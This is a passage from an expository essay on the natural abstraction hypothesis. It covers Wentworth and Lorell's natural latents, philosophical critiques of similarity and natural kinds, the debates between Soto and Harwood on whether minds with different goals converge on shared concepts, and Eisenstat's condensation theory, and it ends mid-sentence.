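| X₁ = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The table divides into two blocks. Either observable reveals the block, and within a block the observables are independent. Wentworth and Lorell show that every exact natural latent has this structure. Some quantity must be computable from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given that quantity.

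The zeros in the table are essential. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy that is wrong one time in ten. The two share 0.53 bits, as with the unreliable line in the earlier coin-toss example. But all four combinations of values can occur, so f₁(0) and f₁(1) must each equal both f₂(0) and f₂(1). The only redundant variable is therefore a constant. A constant can't explain why the bits usually match, so no exact natural latent exists.

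Translation fails here. Alice might use X₁ as her latent and Bob might use X₂. Both latents fully explain the correlation and make the same predictions, but someone who knows Bob's latent still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Allowing approximation doesn't help much, since a constant latent has a mediation error of 0.53 bits and X₁ has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits.

Information theorists have studied this gap since the 1970s, using two definitions of the "common information" of a pair of variables. Peter Gács and János Körner defined it as the largest entropy of any variable that one can compute from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, this is the entropy of the largest redundant variable. Aaron Wyner defined it as the fewest bits about the pair that a variable can carry while making X₁ and X₂ conditionally independent, which measures the smallest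 mediator. The pair's mutual information always lies between the two.

| | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fair bit s, independent noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy that is wrong one time in ten | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

For the noisy copy, a hidden fair bit achieves Wyner's 0.87 bits. X₁ and X₂ are each a copy of this bit that is wrong about 5.3% of the time. An exact natural latent exists only when the three quantities are equal. Otherwise, some of the information X₁ and X₂ share is a statistical tendency that nobody can extract as a definite fact from either one.

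The Gács–Körner quantity is also very fragile. If X₂ contains a copy of s that is wrong only once in a million times, every combination of values becomes possible and the quantity falls from 1 bit to 0. Yet the entropy of s given X₂ is only about 0.00002 bits, so s is still an excellent natural latent by Wentworth and Lorell's approximate definition. This is why they need that definition outside textbook examples.

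### Coins, dice and gases

Wentworth and Lorell work through one approximate example with numbers. Carol has a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and takes the median, which is the majority result. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

X₁ is the first batch and X₂ is the second. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The first batch's median is approximately redundant, because Carol can compute it exactly from the first batch and someone who has seen only the second batch can usually guess it. That person's remaining uncertainty about the median averages 0.058 bits, according to a computer calculation.

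This figure can be checked roughly. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to 1 bit.

With a mediation error of 0 and a redundancy error of 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave halving this bound as an exercise. In the inequality above, H(R|X₁) is zero because the first batch fixes its own median exactly, so the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The median's entropy given the bias, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times too large here but still small enough to be useful.

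However, the median is not a natural latent. The two batches share almost 4 bits of information, since each gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias, while the median contains at most 1 bit. Someone who knows only that most of the first batch were heads can therefore still learn a lot about that batch from the second.

The bias itself seems a better candidate. Wentworth and Lorell use a similar example, 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias. One roll gives almost no information about the bias, so the bias is not redundant over individual rolls. But if X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ is the other 500, each half gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, and the halves are independent given the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore count the bias as an approximate natural latent between the halves. Grouping observables this way usually gives much better error bounds.

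The bias, however, is a real number, and no finite number of rolls or flips can determine all its digits, so meeting the entropy condition requires rounding it. If Carol sorts her coin's bias into ten equal intervals, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the interval, and the batches still share about 1 bit of information once the interval is known. Narrower intervals would explain more of what the batches share, but one batch would then be less likely to determine the right interval. The number of flips therefore limits how precisely the concept "bias" can be translated.

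A gas in a sealed container at equilibrium is a more favourable case. The observables are separate regions, each small compared with the container but still containing an enormous number of molecules. Measuring any one region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Chaos destroys most other connections between distant regions, so temperature also approximately mediates between them.

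The same approach works over time, at finite distances where the Telephone Theorem gave no guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell consider a Markov chain in which, after some number of steps, one part of the state has almost certainly stayed the same and the rest is thoroughly mixed. The earlier two-bit chain copied u exactly and flipped v with probability 0.1 at each step. Between the starting state and the state twenty steps later, u is perfectly redundant and its mediation error is about 0.0001 bits. After only two steps the mediation error is 0.32 bits, because v still carries information about its starting value. If u also flips with probability one in a million at each step, its redundancy error is about 0.0003 bits after twenty steps but almost a full bit after a million. So u is a good natural latent for the long period after v has mixed and before u is likely to have flipped, and stops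 being one afterwards. This answers part of Soares's complaint about infinite systems, although the chain still has to have such a period.

### Latents that contain noise

In an earlier version of the paper (March 2025), Wentworth and Lorell defined redundancy more loosely. With two observables, they required X₁ and X₂ to give the same information about Λ, but neither had to determine its value. They call these *stochastic* natural latents, and use *deterministic* for natural latents whose value each observable determines.

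A commenter on the August 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* ("∃" means "there exists") gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone in the room has goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, the mirror and the skin give the same information about the temperature. For someone who knows the temperature, neither helps to predict the other. The exact temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, although it can't be determined from the mirror. The deterministic natural latent is a single bit that records whether the temperature is above or below that threshold.

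The looser definition gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose Alice's latent is the exact temperature and Bob's is only the single bit. Bob knows everything about Alice's latent that matters for the mirror and the skin, and he can calculate how likely each temperature is, but he can't work out the actual temperature. In general, Alice's latent is then only a *stochastic function* of Bob's, which means his latent fixes its probabilities but not its value. Two natural latents no longer need to determine each other, because Alice could add the result of a private coin toss to hers and it would still count as natural.

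Wentworth and Lorell's earlier theorem also required the two agents' latents to be independent given X₁ and X₂. This had to be assumed because each agent's model specifies how its own latent relates to the observables, but neither specifies how the two latents relate to each other. Alice could always satisfy the assumption by drawing a new value for her latent at random from its distribution given the observables, but this changed the latent she was trying to translate.

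The September 2025 version removed both problems by requiring each observable to determine the latent. A latent that is a function of the observables has no private noise, and its relation to Bob's latent is no longer an open question. The stricter definition covers every system that meets the looser conditions exactly, because Alice can drop the noise and keep only the label of the block. But it might have excluded many systems that meet them only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that these systems also approximately satisfy the stricter definition, and they announced a proof in August 2025.

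Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in one step of the proof after about twenty hours of work, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The flaw didn't affect the translation theorem, which concerns deterministic latents from the start, but it was again unclear how often such latents exist.

Lorell published a new proof in August 2026. He produced it with the help of large language models, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, verified it. It shows that for any stochastic natural latent, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times as large, where C is the same for all pairs of observables with finitely many values. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771, later work reduced it to 96, and numerical tests suggest the smallest possible value is about 2.

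If two observables share 1 bit, a constant latent already has a total error of 1 bit, so the theorem adds nothing unless the stochastic latent's error is below 1/C, or about 0.01 bits when C = 96. The proof therefore shows that the stricter definition loses nothing essential when the errors are tiny, but it offers little help with moderate errors like those of Carol's coin.

### What Alice and Bob must already share

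The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, which excludes some interesting cases. For example, if a gas was once hot on one side of its container and cold on the other, the motions of its molecules still contain traces of that history. An ordinary observer can't use these traces, so for her the regions of the gas are independent given the temperature. An observer with enough data and computing power could use them to predict one region from another even given the temperature, so temperature alone would not be a mediator for that observer. The theorem doesn't apply to these two observers because they assign different probabilities.

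The two agents must also agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, because changing the division can create or destroy a natural latent. The die's bias, for example, is a natural latent when the thousand rolls are split into two halves, but not when each roll is treated as a separate part.

Even with an agreed division, there is often no natural latent, as with the noisy copy. Many everyday concepts have a similar problem because their evidence is spread over many parts. A single carbon atom from a dog looks the same as one from a cat, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms. It might be redundant over pieces large enough to contain DNA, or over photographs of the whole animal, but someone would have to show this for each concept. Wentworth and Lorell also leave it to agents to discover which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. The theorem shows that a function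 from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but that function could be very hard to find or compute.

The guarantee covers translation in only one direction. If Alice's latent is the temperature and Bob's is the position and velocity of every molecule in one region, Bob can calculate Alice's latent, but she can't calculate his. Bob may also base his decisions on details that her concept leaves out. Each agent can translate the other's latent only when both latents are natural.

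## The view that every abstraction serves a purpose

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee applies only to agents who already make the same predictions about the same observables. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis suspect that most shared concepts likewise come from similarities between minds, in their senses, limits and goals. In their view, a mind with other goals would divide up the same world differently. Philosophers laid the basis for this objection decades earlier by asking what makes two things alike.

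### Why likeness needs a weighting

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that two swans have no more properties in common than a swan and a duckling, if every possible predicate counts as a property. Under that condition, the number of shared properties can't explain why the two swans seem more alike. Watanabe called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

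Suppose the world contains only two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. Each predicate corresponds to the set of objects it is true of, and there are 2³ = 8 such sets.

| Pair | Predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B} and {A, B, D} |
| A and D | {A, D} and {A, B, D} |
| B and D | {B, D} and {A, B, D} |

Every pair shares exactly two predicates. The philosopher Nelson Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a French translation of his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, gives the same count and a general formula. With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, because a predicate true of both can be true or false of each of the other n − 2 objects. Another 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are true of the first object but not the second, and another 2ⁿ⁻² are true of the second but not the first. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same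 degree?*, calculates that if resemblance is the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one of the two objects has, it equals one third for every pair.

The same is true of the three coin tosses in the first section, where any two states had the same answer to half of all yes-or-no questions.

A predicate built from the birds' features can pick out {A, D}, so we can't dismiss the set as only a list while treating "white" as a real feature of the swans. Suppose swan A hatched first. Then "white if and only if it hatched first" is true of A, which is white and hatched first, and of D, which is neither. It is false of B, which is white but didn't hatch first. To exclude this predicate, or give it less weight than "white", we need a reason beyond the counting.

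Blumson examines several ways of shortening the list of properties. If we drop the predicates that are true of nothing, every pair of objects shares two of the rest. If we keep only the most specific descriptions, no two different objects share anything. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed "white and feathered" as a property but not "not white" or "white or feathered", and Blumson argues that these rules leave each object with just one property. In all three cases, any two different objects still resemble each other to the same degree. Blumson concludes that some properties must carry more weight than others. He leaves open whether the weights measure importance to somebody, as Goodman thought, or an objective naturalness, as the philosopher David Lewis thought.

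Goodman considered importance too changeable to be a firm basis for anything. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Similarly, if one glass holds water, another hydrochloric acid and a third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye, the first two look most alike because both liquids are clear. But a thirsty person needs to group the plain water with the dyed water.

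Even a single physical scale doesn't always determine which things are most alike. Goodman asked whether middle C is more like the C an octave above it or the D next to it. The D is closer in frequency, but a musician may well say the higher C is more similar.

The critics argue that similarity needs weights and that purposes supply them. The theorem shows only that weights are needed. It counts predicates without measuring how often they occur together, as Wentworth's definitions do. Someone who learns that a bird is a swan can predict its neck, its feet and much of its genome, but learning that it is "white if and only if it hatched first" would let them predict very little else. If facts like these provide the weights, a theory of similarity still needs a bias, but that bias can come from the world rather than from a purpose.

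### Green and grue

Goodman's best-known argument challenges the idea that past observations can provide such a bias. He defined an object as *grue* if someone examines it before time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and since t is still in the future, every one is also grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support both the prediction that an emerald first examined after t will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

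Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words one starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" includes a date, t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* shows that the reverse is also possible, using a second invented word, *bleen*, which swaps the two colours. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so in their language the definition of "green" would include the date.

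Grue has the same structure as the coin tosses. Suppose one bit, *a*, records whether a stone is green rather than blue, and another, *b*, records whether someone examines it before *t*. Then the stone is grue exactly when *a* and *b* match, and it is green exactly when the bit for "grue" matches *b*. So we can start with either green or grue and use *b* to define the other. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe treats grue and the ugly duckling as two cases of one kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language.

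Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*, the idea that we should prefer "green" because people have used it in many more past predictions than "grue". This describes human practice well, but it makes the choice of concepts depend on the history of a language. A mind with a different history would have no reason to share our choice.

Someone who believes in natural abstractions can answer that "green" and "grue" are symmetrical only in grammar and meaning. A device that detects green has to respond to the wavelength of light, while one that detects grue also needs a clock or a record of which stones people have examined, whichever language its builder speaks. A follower of Goodman could redescribe the light and the clock in equally strange terms, so this answer will persuade only those who accept physics as the standard of what stays the same. Wentworth does, since his argument starts from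 local physical interactions.

### Real kinds, and too many of them

Lewis also relied on physics. He thought that a few properties, such as the mass and charge of particles, are perfectly natural, and that others are natural to varying degrees. This would give the weights a source outside anyone's purposes. But Blumson notes that ordinary objects don't usually resemble each other in their fundamental physical properties. Swans and ducklings consist of the same kinds of particles, so listing those kinds doesn't explain why "swan" is a better concept than "swan or teapot".

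The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an account that suits swans better, in which a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Swans share most of their traits because they have common ancestors and breed with one another. No single property is essential, so an albino tiger is still a tiger. Boyd's account resembles Wentworth's comparison of concepts to clusters of data points, but it also explains why the clusters exist and why we can expect the next member to share most of the same properties.

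John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, accepts that such divisions are real but thinks there are very many of them, a position he calls *promiscuous realism*. In a critical discussion of this position, Robert Wilson quotes Dupré's claim that there is "no God-given, unique way to classify" the products of evolution. For Dupré, the best way depends on the organisms and on what the classification is for. In his reply to Wilson, *Promiscuous Realism* (1996), Dupré argues that evolutionary, ecological and morphological facts are connected, but that we have no good reason to expect them to produce the same groups. For example, a dolphin belongs with bats by ancestry, but with sharks by body shape and place in the food chain.

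Wentworth placed whales near the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster. Dupré's view suggests instead that the geneticist and the ecologist each classify whales by real facts about them, and that neither classification is the only true one.

Dupré's view is closer to Wentworth's than Goodman's is. Both Dupré and Wentworth hold that purposes select among divisions that exist whatever our purposes are. But Wentworth needs the set of divisions to be fairly small and discrete, while Dupré thinks there are countless legitimate ones, which may cut across each other in endlessly complex ways. If Dupré is right, knowing that a concept follows a real division does little to help us predict which concepts another mind will have.

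Whether concepts depend on purposes may vary by subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses the chemical elements to illustrate the idea that kinds have essences, biological species to illustrate property clusters, and psychiatric categories to illustrate promiscuous realism. A mind that studied chemistry without knowing about gold would be missing something, but whether it would need our list of mental disorders is much less clear.

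Goodman went further than Dupré and claimed that people in some sense make the things they describe. His favourite example was the Big Dipper, which exists as a group only because someone picked out those stars and named them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam answered that this may be plausible for the Big Dipper but not for the stars in it. Convention partly determines what counts as a star, but not whether stars exist. A purpose can likewise change what a concept covers without creating the things it refers to.

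### How people sort things

Psychologists have found that people readily form categories to suit a purpose. Lawrence Barsalou called these *ad hoc categories*. One example is "things to save from a fire", which includes children, pets, photograph albums and passports. These have almost nothing in common apart from a person's wish to save them. Barsalou reported in 1983 that people still judge some members to be better examples than others, just as they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

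He also found that ad hoc categories are much less established in memory than common ones such as "fruit" or "furniture". Unlike most common categories, they don't group things by properties that tend to occur together in the world. So a purpose can produce a new category in seconds, but the categories people keep are largely the ones believers in natural abstractions would expect. People also build the new category from concepts they already have, since nobody can put the dog on the list without the concept of a dog.

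Amos Tversky studied judgements of similarity and found that they depend on how one asks. People typically say that North Korea is more like China than China is like North Korea. If similarity were a distance, the two answers would have to be the same. Tversky instead described each object by a set of features and proposed

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A∖B) − β f(B∖A).

Here A and B are the features of the two objects, and f measures how much a set of features stands out. The first term raises the score for shared features, and the other two lower it for features that only one object has. If α is larger than β, the features that only the first-named object has get more weight. China has many prominent features that North Korea lacks, so naming China first lowers the score.

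How similar two things seem also depends on what else is being compared. If every country on a list is European, people ignore that shared feature. When an experimenter adds a country from another continent, people start to take it into account, and they may change their judgements of how similar the European countries are to each other. Douglas Medin and colleagues later argued that people often choose the relevant features while making the comparison. If stripes are given enough weight, a barber's pole is more similar to a zebra than a horse is.

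These results support Goodman's claim that overall similarity has no fixed value. They are weaker evidence that concepts change with purpose, because someone who starts to pay attention to whether countries are European already had the concept "European" and has only given it more weight. Tversky's formula allows for this by weighting features differently in different contexts.

Agreement among people is weak evidence for natural abstractions, because people have similar bodies and needs. For example, people everywhere could group tigers together because they all need to avoid being killed by them, and those who didn't see the likeness would probably have died young. To find out whether a shared concept comes from the world or from a shared need, we have to compare agents that have different needs in the same world.

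### One particle in a gas

In 2024, the AI alignment researcher Martín Soto applied this view to a gas, one of Wentworth's standard examples. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction for people because they care about large-scale patterns, and that they care about these because they are large-scale patterns themselves. Someone who cared only about the exact position of one particle would have no use for pressure.

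Wentworth disagreed. This person might observe the gas now and want to predict where the particle will be later. Pressure, temperature and volume summarise almost everything the earlier state reveals about the later one, unless the two times are close together. The particle's position is part of the later state, so the same three numbers are also a good summary for her question. Wentworth allowed one exception: questions about such fine detail need no abstraction, because no observation improves on a guess.

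Soto was not convinced. The possible states of the gas can be grouped by pressure or by the particle's position, and the two groupings cut across each other. Learning the pressure gives no information about where the particle is, so tracking the pressure doesn't help locate it.

Wentworth's and Soto's claims are compatible. After enough time, the person can only say that the particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the container. Pressure, temperature and volume are then a sufficient statistic for her question, as Wentworth said. But the shape of the container is sufficient on its own, so the smallest summary leaves out pressure, as Soto said. Calling pressure a natural abstraction for her question means only that it belongs to a summary that keeps all the relevant information, and she may still have no reason to use it.

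Wentworth next argued that people don't choose what to track. Their senses determine which states they can tell apart, and ordinary senses are far too coarse to follow molecules through the chaos described earlier. Their only remaining choice is to discard more detail than pressure, temperature and volume already leave out.

How long she must wait depends on what she can observe. A molecule in still air drifts only about a centimetre in the first second. In a box ten centimetres wide, a rough reading of the particle's position would improve her predictions for about a minute if she could tag it. During that minute, "where the particle was" is a useful abstraction for her, and other observers can't use it.

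Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because an observer with different senses could distinguish different states and might arrive at different summaries. They may also depend on the goal, if we define them as summaries for a particular variable rather than of everything the senses provide. Wentworth agreed with this description.

This concession affects his theory less than it may seem to, because Natural latents already required two agents to share their observables. Observers with equally blurred senses would have the same summary of everything they can observe, whatever their goals. Soto added that the goals of evolved creatures tend to follow their senses, since an animal couldn't act on a goal whose object it couldn't detect. He considered dependence on the senses manageable for AI, because developers can train a system on large-scale tasks. He was more concerned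 that a system might acquire a goal about tiny molecular patterns during training and reshape its concepts to suit that goal. Wentworth replied that a generally intelligent system would learn the widely useful abstractions anyway, and Soto suggested removing the dependence on observers and goals by averaging over them.

### Two agents and thirty-six pixels

Alfred Harwood, who later helped find the flaw in the first proof about stochastic natural latents, argued more directly against the hypothesis in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He claimed that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are alike, and he listed four ways they have to be similar.

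| What has to be similar | Harwood's example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Senses | A system with a colour camera forms the concept "blue", but one with a black-and-white camera does not. |
| Environment | Someone from the isolated North Sentinel Island has no concept of a laptop. |
| Constraints and selection pressures | A tarantula that sits through lectures on Bulgarian history still has no concept of Bulgaria. |
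| Goals | Honeybees recognise the dance that reports nectar 40 metres away, and most people don't. |

The honeybee example is imperfect because bees differ from people in all these respects. Harwood therefore designed a small game in which only the goals differ. The world is a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps, the agent receives a score and the board resets to a random pattern.

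Agent A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. It could play perfectly with 72 rules, one for each combination of pixel and colour. If its designers penalise long programs, it will probably learn four rules about the "top half" and "bottom half" instead. Agent B has the same senses, board and limits, but gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the central 4-by-4 square. Harwood expects B to form the concepts "rim" and "centre" and to have no use for "top half" and "bottom half". He presents this as a thought experiment and did not train the agents.

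The two pairs of concepts are statistically independent. Each half of the board contains 10 rim pixels and 8 central ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim (the mutual information is 0 bits). The agents want the same colour on 18 of the 36 pixels, as one would expect by chance.

However, the board is an unusual world. Each pixel starts with a random colour and keeps it until an agent flips it, so no part of the board carries information about any other part. By Wentworth and Lorell's definition, the only natural latent between two regions of the starting board is a constant. The hypothesis therefore gives no reason to expect either agent to form the concept of a half or a rim, and only the score could lead it to one. Both agents do have to represent the game's one physical rule, that the cursor moves one square at a time, as well as the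 cursor's position and the colour of the square beneath it. So they differ only in the concepts that the score requires.

A commenter pointed out that the result changes if both agents play on one board. Agent A then has to predict what B will do, which requires the concepts "rim" and "centre". An agent has a reason to learn another agent's concepts once that other agent's purposes are part of the environment.

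Defenders of the hypothesis might make a similar point about bees, since people can understand the dance when they hear it described. Harwood answers that people learn this only if they particularly want to understand bees, and that even then it took researchers years. He objects to calling this natural convergence because the phrase suggests that minds will end up with the same concepts without trying.

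Another commenter challenged the condition about senses. Some people who can neither see nor hear learn to follow speech by feeling a speaker's face and throat, and Helen Keller learned to speak. They can use the same concepts as other people, which is good evidence that minds with different senses can share concepts. It is weaker evidence that such minds would develop the same concepts independently, because Keller had teachers who already had them.

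### The charge of triviality

Harwood concluded that the hypothesis can avoid his counterexamples by requiring similarity in all four respects. But then it comes close to what he called the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that minds converge if they are identical. He also challenged others to name any abstraction, and said he would describe a mind that lacks it by changing the mind's senses, limits or goals.

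Commenters answered Harwood's challenge with the counting numbers, "empty" and "full", and "bigger" and "smaller". These concepts may well be very widely shared, but the challenge is too easy for Harwood to win. A mind that does almost nothing needs almost no concepts, so for any concept, some mind lacks it. The hypothesis is about a wide variety of minds, not all minds. Harwood accepted that the hypothesis could be rescued by stating precisely how wide the variety is and how similar the minds must be, but said he had found no work that did this.

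He also distinguished the claim that the world has an objectively best set of abstractions from the claim that this set is the most useful one for most minds. People tend to confuse the two, but proving the first would not prove the second, because many minds might never use the best set. For example, general relativity may be the correct account of gravity, but an agent might not care about gravity, might find the mathematics too hard, or might have goals for which Newton's theory is good enough.

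Of the four conditions, Wentworth accepted without reservation only that the minds must deal with mostly the same environment. He thought that different senses delay convergence but don't prevent it, since people came to use infrared and radio waves without being able to see them. He said that if generally capable minds with different constraints and goals failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. He therefore rejected the trivial version of it.

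Wentworth argues that convergence should happen because reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses natural abstractions, although a particular system may use only some of them. An agent that reasons about every particle instead of using abstractions will get correct answers, but it may need exponentially more computation or data. An agent that uses an abstraction that doesn't fit the world can reason with little computation or data, but its predictions will be wrong.

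This answer doesn't refute all of Harwood's case. The amount of computation matters only to a mind with limited resources, so the claim brings back a version of his condition about constraints, though a mild one, because every real mind has limits. The formal results described earlier also don't measure computation, so no theorem yet supports the part of the claim about needing little of it.

The word "correct" causes more difficulty, because a summary is correct only with respect to some set of questions. On the pixel board, "top half" lets an agent reason correctly about A's score with little computation, and "rim" does the same for B's. If both count as natural, the two agents still have different concepts, and their goals explain the difference. If neither counts, an agent can reason correctly with little computation without using natural abstractions.

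The first option is closer to what Wentworth says elsewhere about values selecting from a fixed set, and it still makes a substantive claim. There are about 34 billion ways to divide 36 pixels into two groups, and some scoring rule would reward each of them. But most of them are irregular, and an agent could store them only by listing pixels one by one. There are fewer than 2,048 descriptions of at most ten bits, so in any given language fewer than 2,048 divisions can be described that briefly. An agent with little memory has to choose from these, whatever its scoring rule. Someone trying to understand agent B could then search the list for B's concept, even if she had never needed to think about rims.

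## The view that abstractions serve a range of questions

The intermediate position between Wentworth and his critics is that naturalness is a matter of degree, so an abstraction that helps with a thousand questions is more natural than one that helps with two.

Wentworth gave Soto one reason an agent would want such abstractions. In some games, players don't find out until late what they have to do to win. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information that will help whatever the goal turns out to be. An agent that is unsure of its future goals has to prepare for many questions, including some it will never ask. The difficulty is to define how widely useful an abstraction is without assuming the answer.

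### Averaging over observers and goals

Soto suggested calling something a natural abstraction if it is, on average, a good summary for most observers and goals. He expected "on average" to be hard to define.

One possible definition uses the fraction of the relevant information that a summary keeps. Let Y₁, Y₂ and so on be the answers to the questions that various agents ask about a system X. Give question i a weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. A summary T then scores

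w₁ · I(T;Y₁)/I(X;Y₁) + w₂ · I(T;Y₂)/I(X;Y₂) + ...

For example, let X consist of four fair, independent bits, s, a, b and c, and let the answers to three questions be the pairs (s,a), (s,b) and (s,c). Suppose a summary can keep only one bit. Keeping s provides half of every answer, so it scores 1/2 whatever the weights are. Keeping a provides half of one answer and nothing about the others, so it scores 1/6 with equal weights. No choice of weights puts a ahead of s.

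This changes if some agents want only a. If the question "What is a?" has weight v and the other three questions share the rest equally, s scores (1 − v)/2 and a scores v + (1 − v)/6, so a scores higher when v exceeds one quarter. Which bit is more natural therefore depends on how many agents of each kind we include.

Giving every conceivable question the same weight doesn't favor s over a bit defined by an arbitrary list of eight states. X has sixteen equally likely states, and relabeling them doesn't change the complete list of yes-or-no questions about them, so every bit that splits the states into two groups of eight gets the same average score. This is Watanabe's ugly duckling problem again. We could instead average over existing agents, or over those that a certain kind of training produces, but each population may give a different result. Soto also noted that an average is of little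 use if observers' abstractions differ greatly, so what matters is how much they converge in practice.

In *Emergence of common concepts, symmetries and conformity in agent groups*, Möller and Polani (2023) simulated a group of agents that each formed its own representation of a simple environment by maximising information. The representations differed somewhat. Using a variant of the information bottleneck, Möller and Polani extracted one "common conceptualization" for the group, which appeared to capture more of the environment's regularity. They could also make an agent conform to it without optimising the agent again from scratch. However, all the agents followed the same principle, so their method is closer to averaging over observers than over goals.

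### Small changes of goal

Alex Altair, who had discussed the hypothesis with Harwood, proposed a test that doesn't require an average. As Harwood reports in *Abstractions are not Natural*, Altair suggested that a small change in an agent's goal might change its abstractions only slightly, while a large change in its abstractions would require an exponentially different goal. Strange goals would still lead to strange abstractions, but these goals would be contrived and complex. Harwood found the idea promising, but added that someone would first have to define similarity between goals and between sets of abstractions.

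We can try this on Harwood's board of 36 pixels by counting the pixels that two agents want in different colours. Agent A wants a black top half and a white bottom half. If we change the colour it wants for one pixel, it can keep its old rule and add one exception. Agent B wants a white rim and a black centre, which differs from A's goal in 18 pixels, so we can turn A's goal into B's in 18 steps. For the first eight steps, the goal is shorter to describe as "top half" plus exceptions than as "centre" plus exceptions. The two descriptions are equally short at the ninth step, and after that "centre" is shorter.

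So the abstraction stays the same through eight changes and is then replaced by an unrelated abstraction. If natural abstractions form a discrete set, as Wentworth claims, such jumps must occur somewhere, and a tiny change of goal near a jump can have a large effect. Altair's condition could then hold for most small changes but not all.

We can also infer little from stability near one goal about agents whose goals are far apart. There are about 69 billion ways to colour the board, and only about one in 1,700 differs from A's target in eight pixels or fewer. Stable abstractions would produce wide agreement only if agents' goals were concentrated in a few such neighbourhoods. An agent that uses no abstraction and stores the right colour for every pixel also passes the stability test, because changing one pixel of the target changes only one entry in its table. Stability therefore has to be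 combined with a requirement that the agent's description be short.

### Storing information so that it is easy to look up

Sam Eisenstat developed a more detailed theory, called *condensation*, in a 2025 paper. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks must be able to answer a fixed list of questions, and they keep the information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The system is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better. The amount of calculation the clerks do doesn't count, so this theory also ignores limits on computing power.

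In Demski's example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. The clerks could explain differential equations in both notebooks, but a visitor who asked about both subjects would then get the explanation twice. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged for both subjects, avoids the repetition. In condensation, concepts are shared notebooks like this one.

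Ordinary compression instead aims to make the whole record as short as possible, and a reader usually has to decompress it before answering anything. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) describes this as a general limitation, noting that information theory measures what a representation preserves but largely leaves open how its concepts are organised. Condensation imposes some organisation by penalising the amount people have to read.

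In the example with four bits s, a, b and c, the answers to the three questions are again (s,a), (s,b) and (s,c). The clerks could put all four bits in one file, keep a separate file for each answer, or put s in a shared note and a, b and c in three private notes, one bit in each.

| | Least possible | One file | Separate files | Shared note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits stored | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
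| Bits read for one question | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bits read for two questions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Bits read for all three | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The minimum amount that must be read is the entropy of the answers. Only the shared note achieves this minimum in every row, and s becomes a concept because answering several questions requires it.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives the same example with words. A coin toss picks the topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two on that topic ("cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools). The topic is the bit that all three words share. Kirchner also tried filing the topic under only the second and third words. The first word's file then had to include the topic too, so anyone who asked about the first two words read it twice.

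The separate files require more reading than the shared note only when someone asks several questions together. Demski finds this part of the theory hard to justify, since one can treat two questions as one longer question. He suggests counting storage as well as reading. The shared note would then be better even if every visitor asked only one question, because it stores 4 bits and the separate files store 6.

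### What two good filing systems have in common

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation*, restate Eisenstat's definitions and main theorems. Let X₁, ..., Xₙ be the answers to the questions on the list. For each group A of questions, let Y(A) be the note that has tags for exactly those questions. Many of these notes can be empty, but it must be possible to work out each answer from the notes with its tag. When someone asks a set B of questions, the *conditioned score* is

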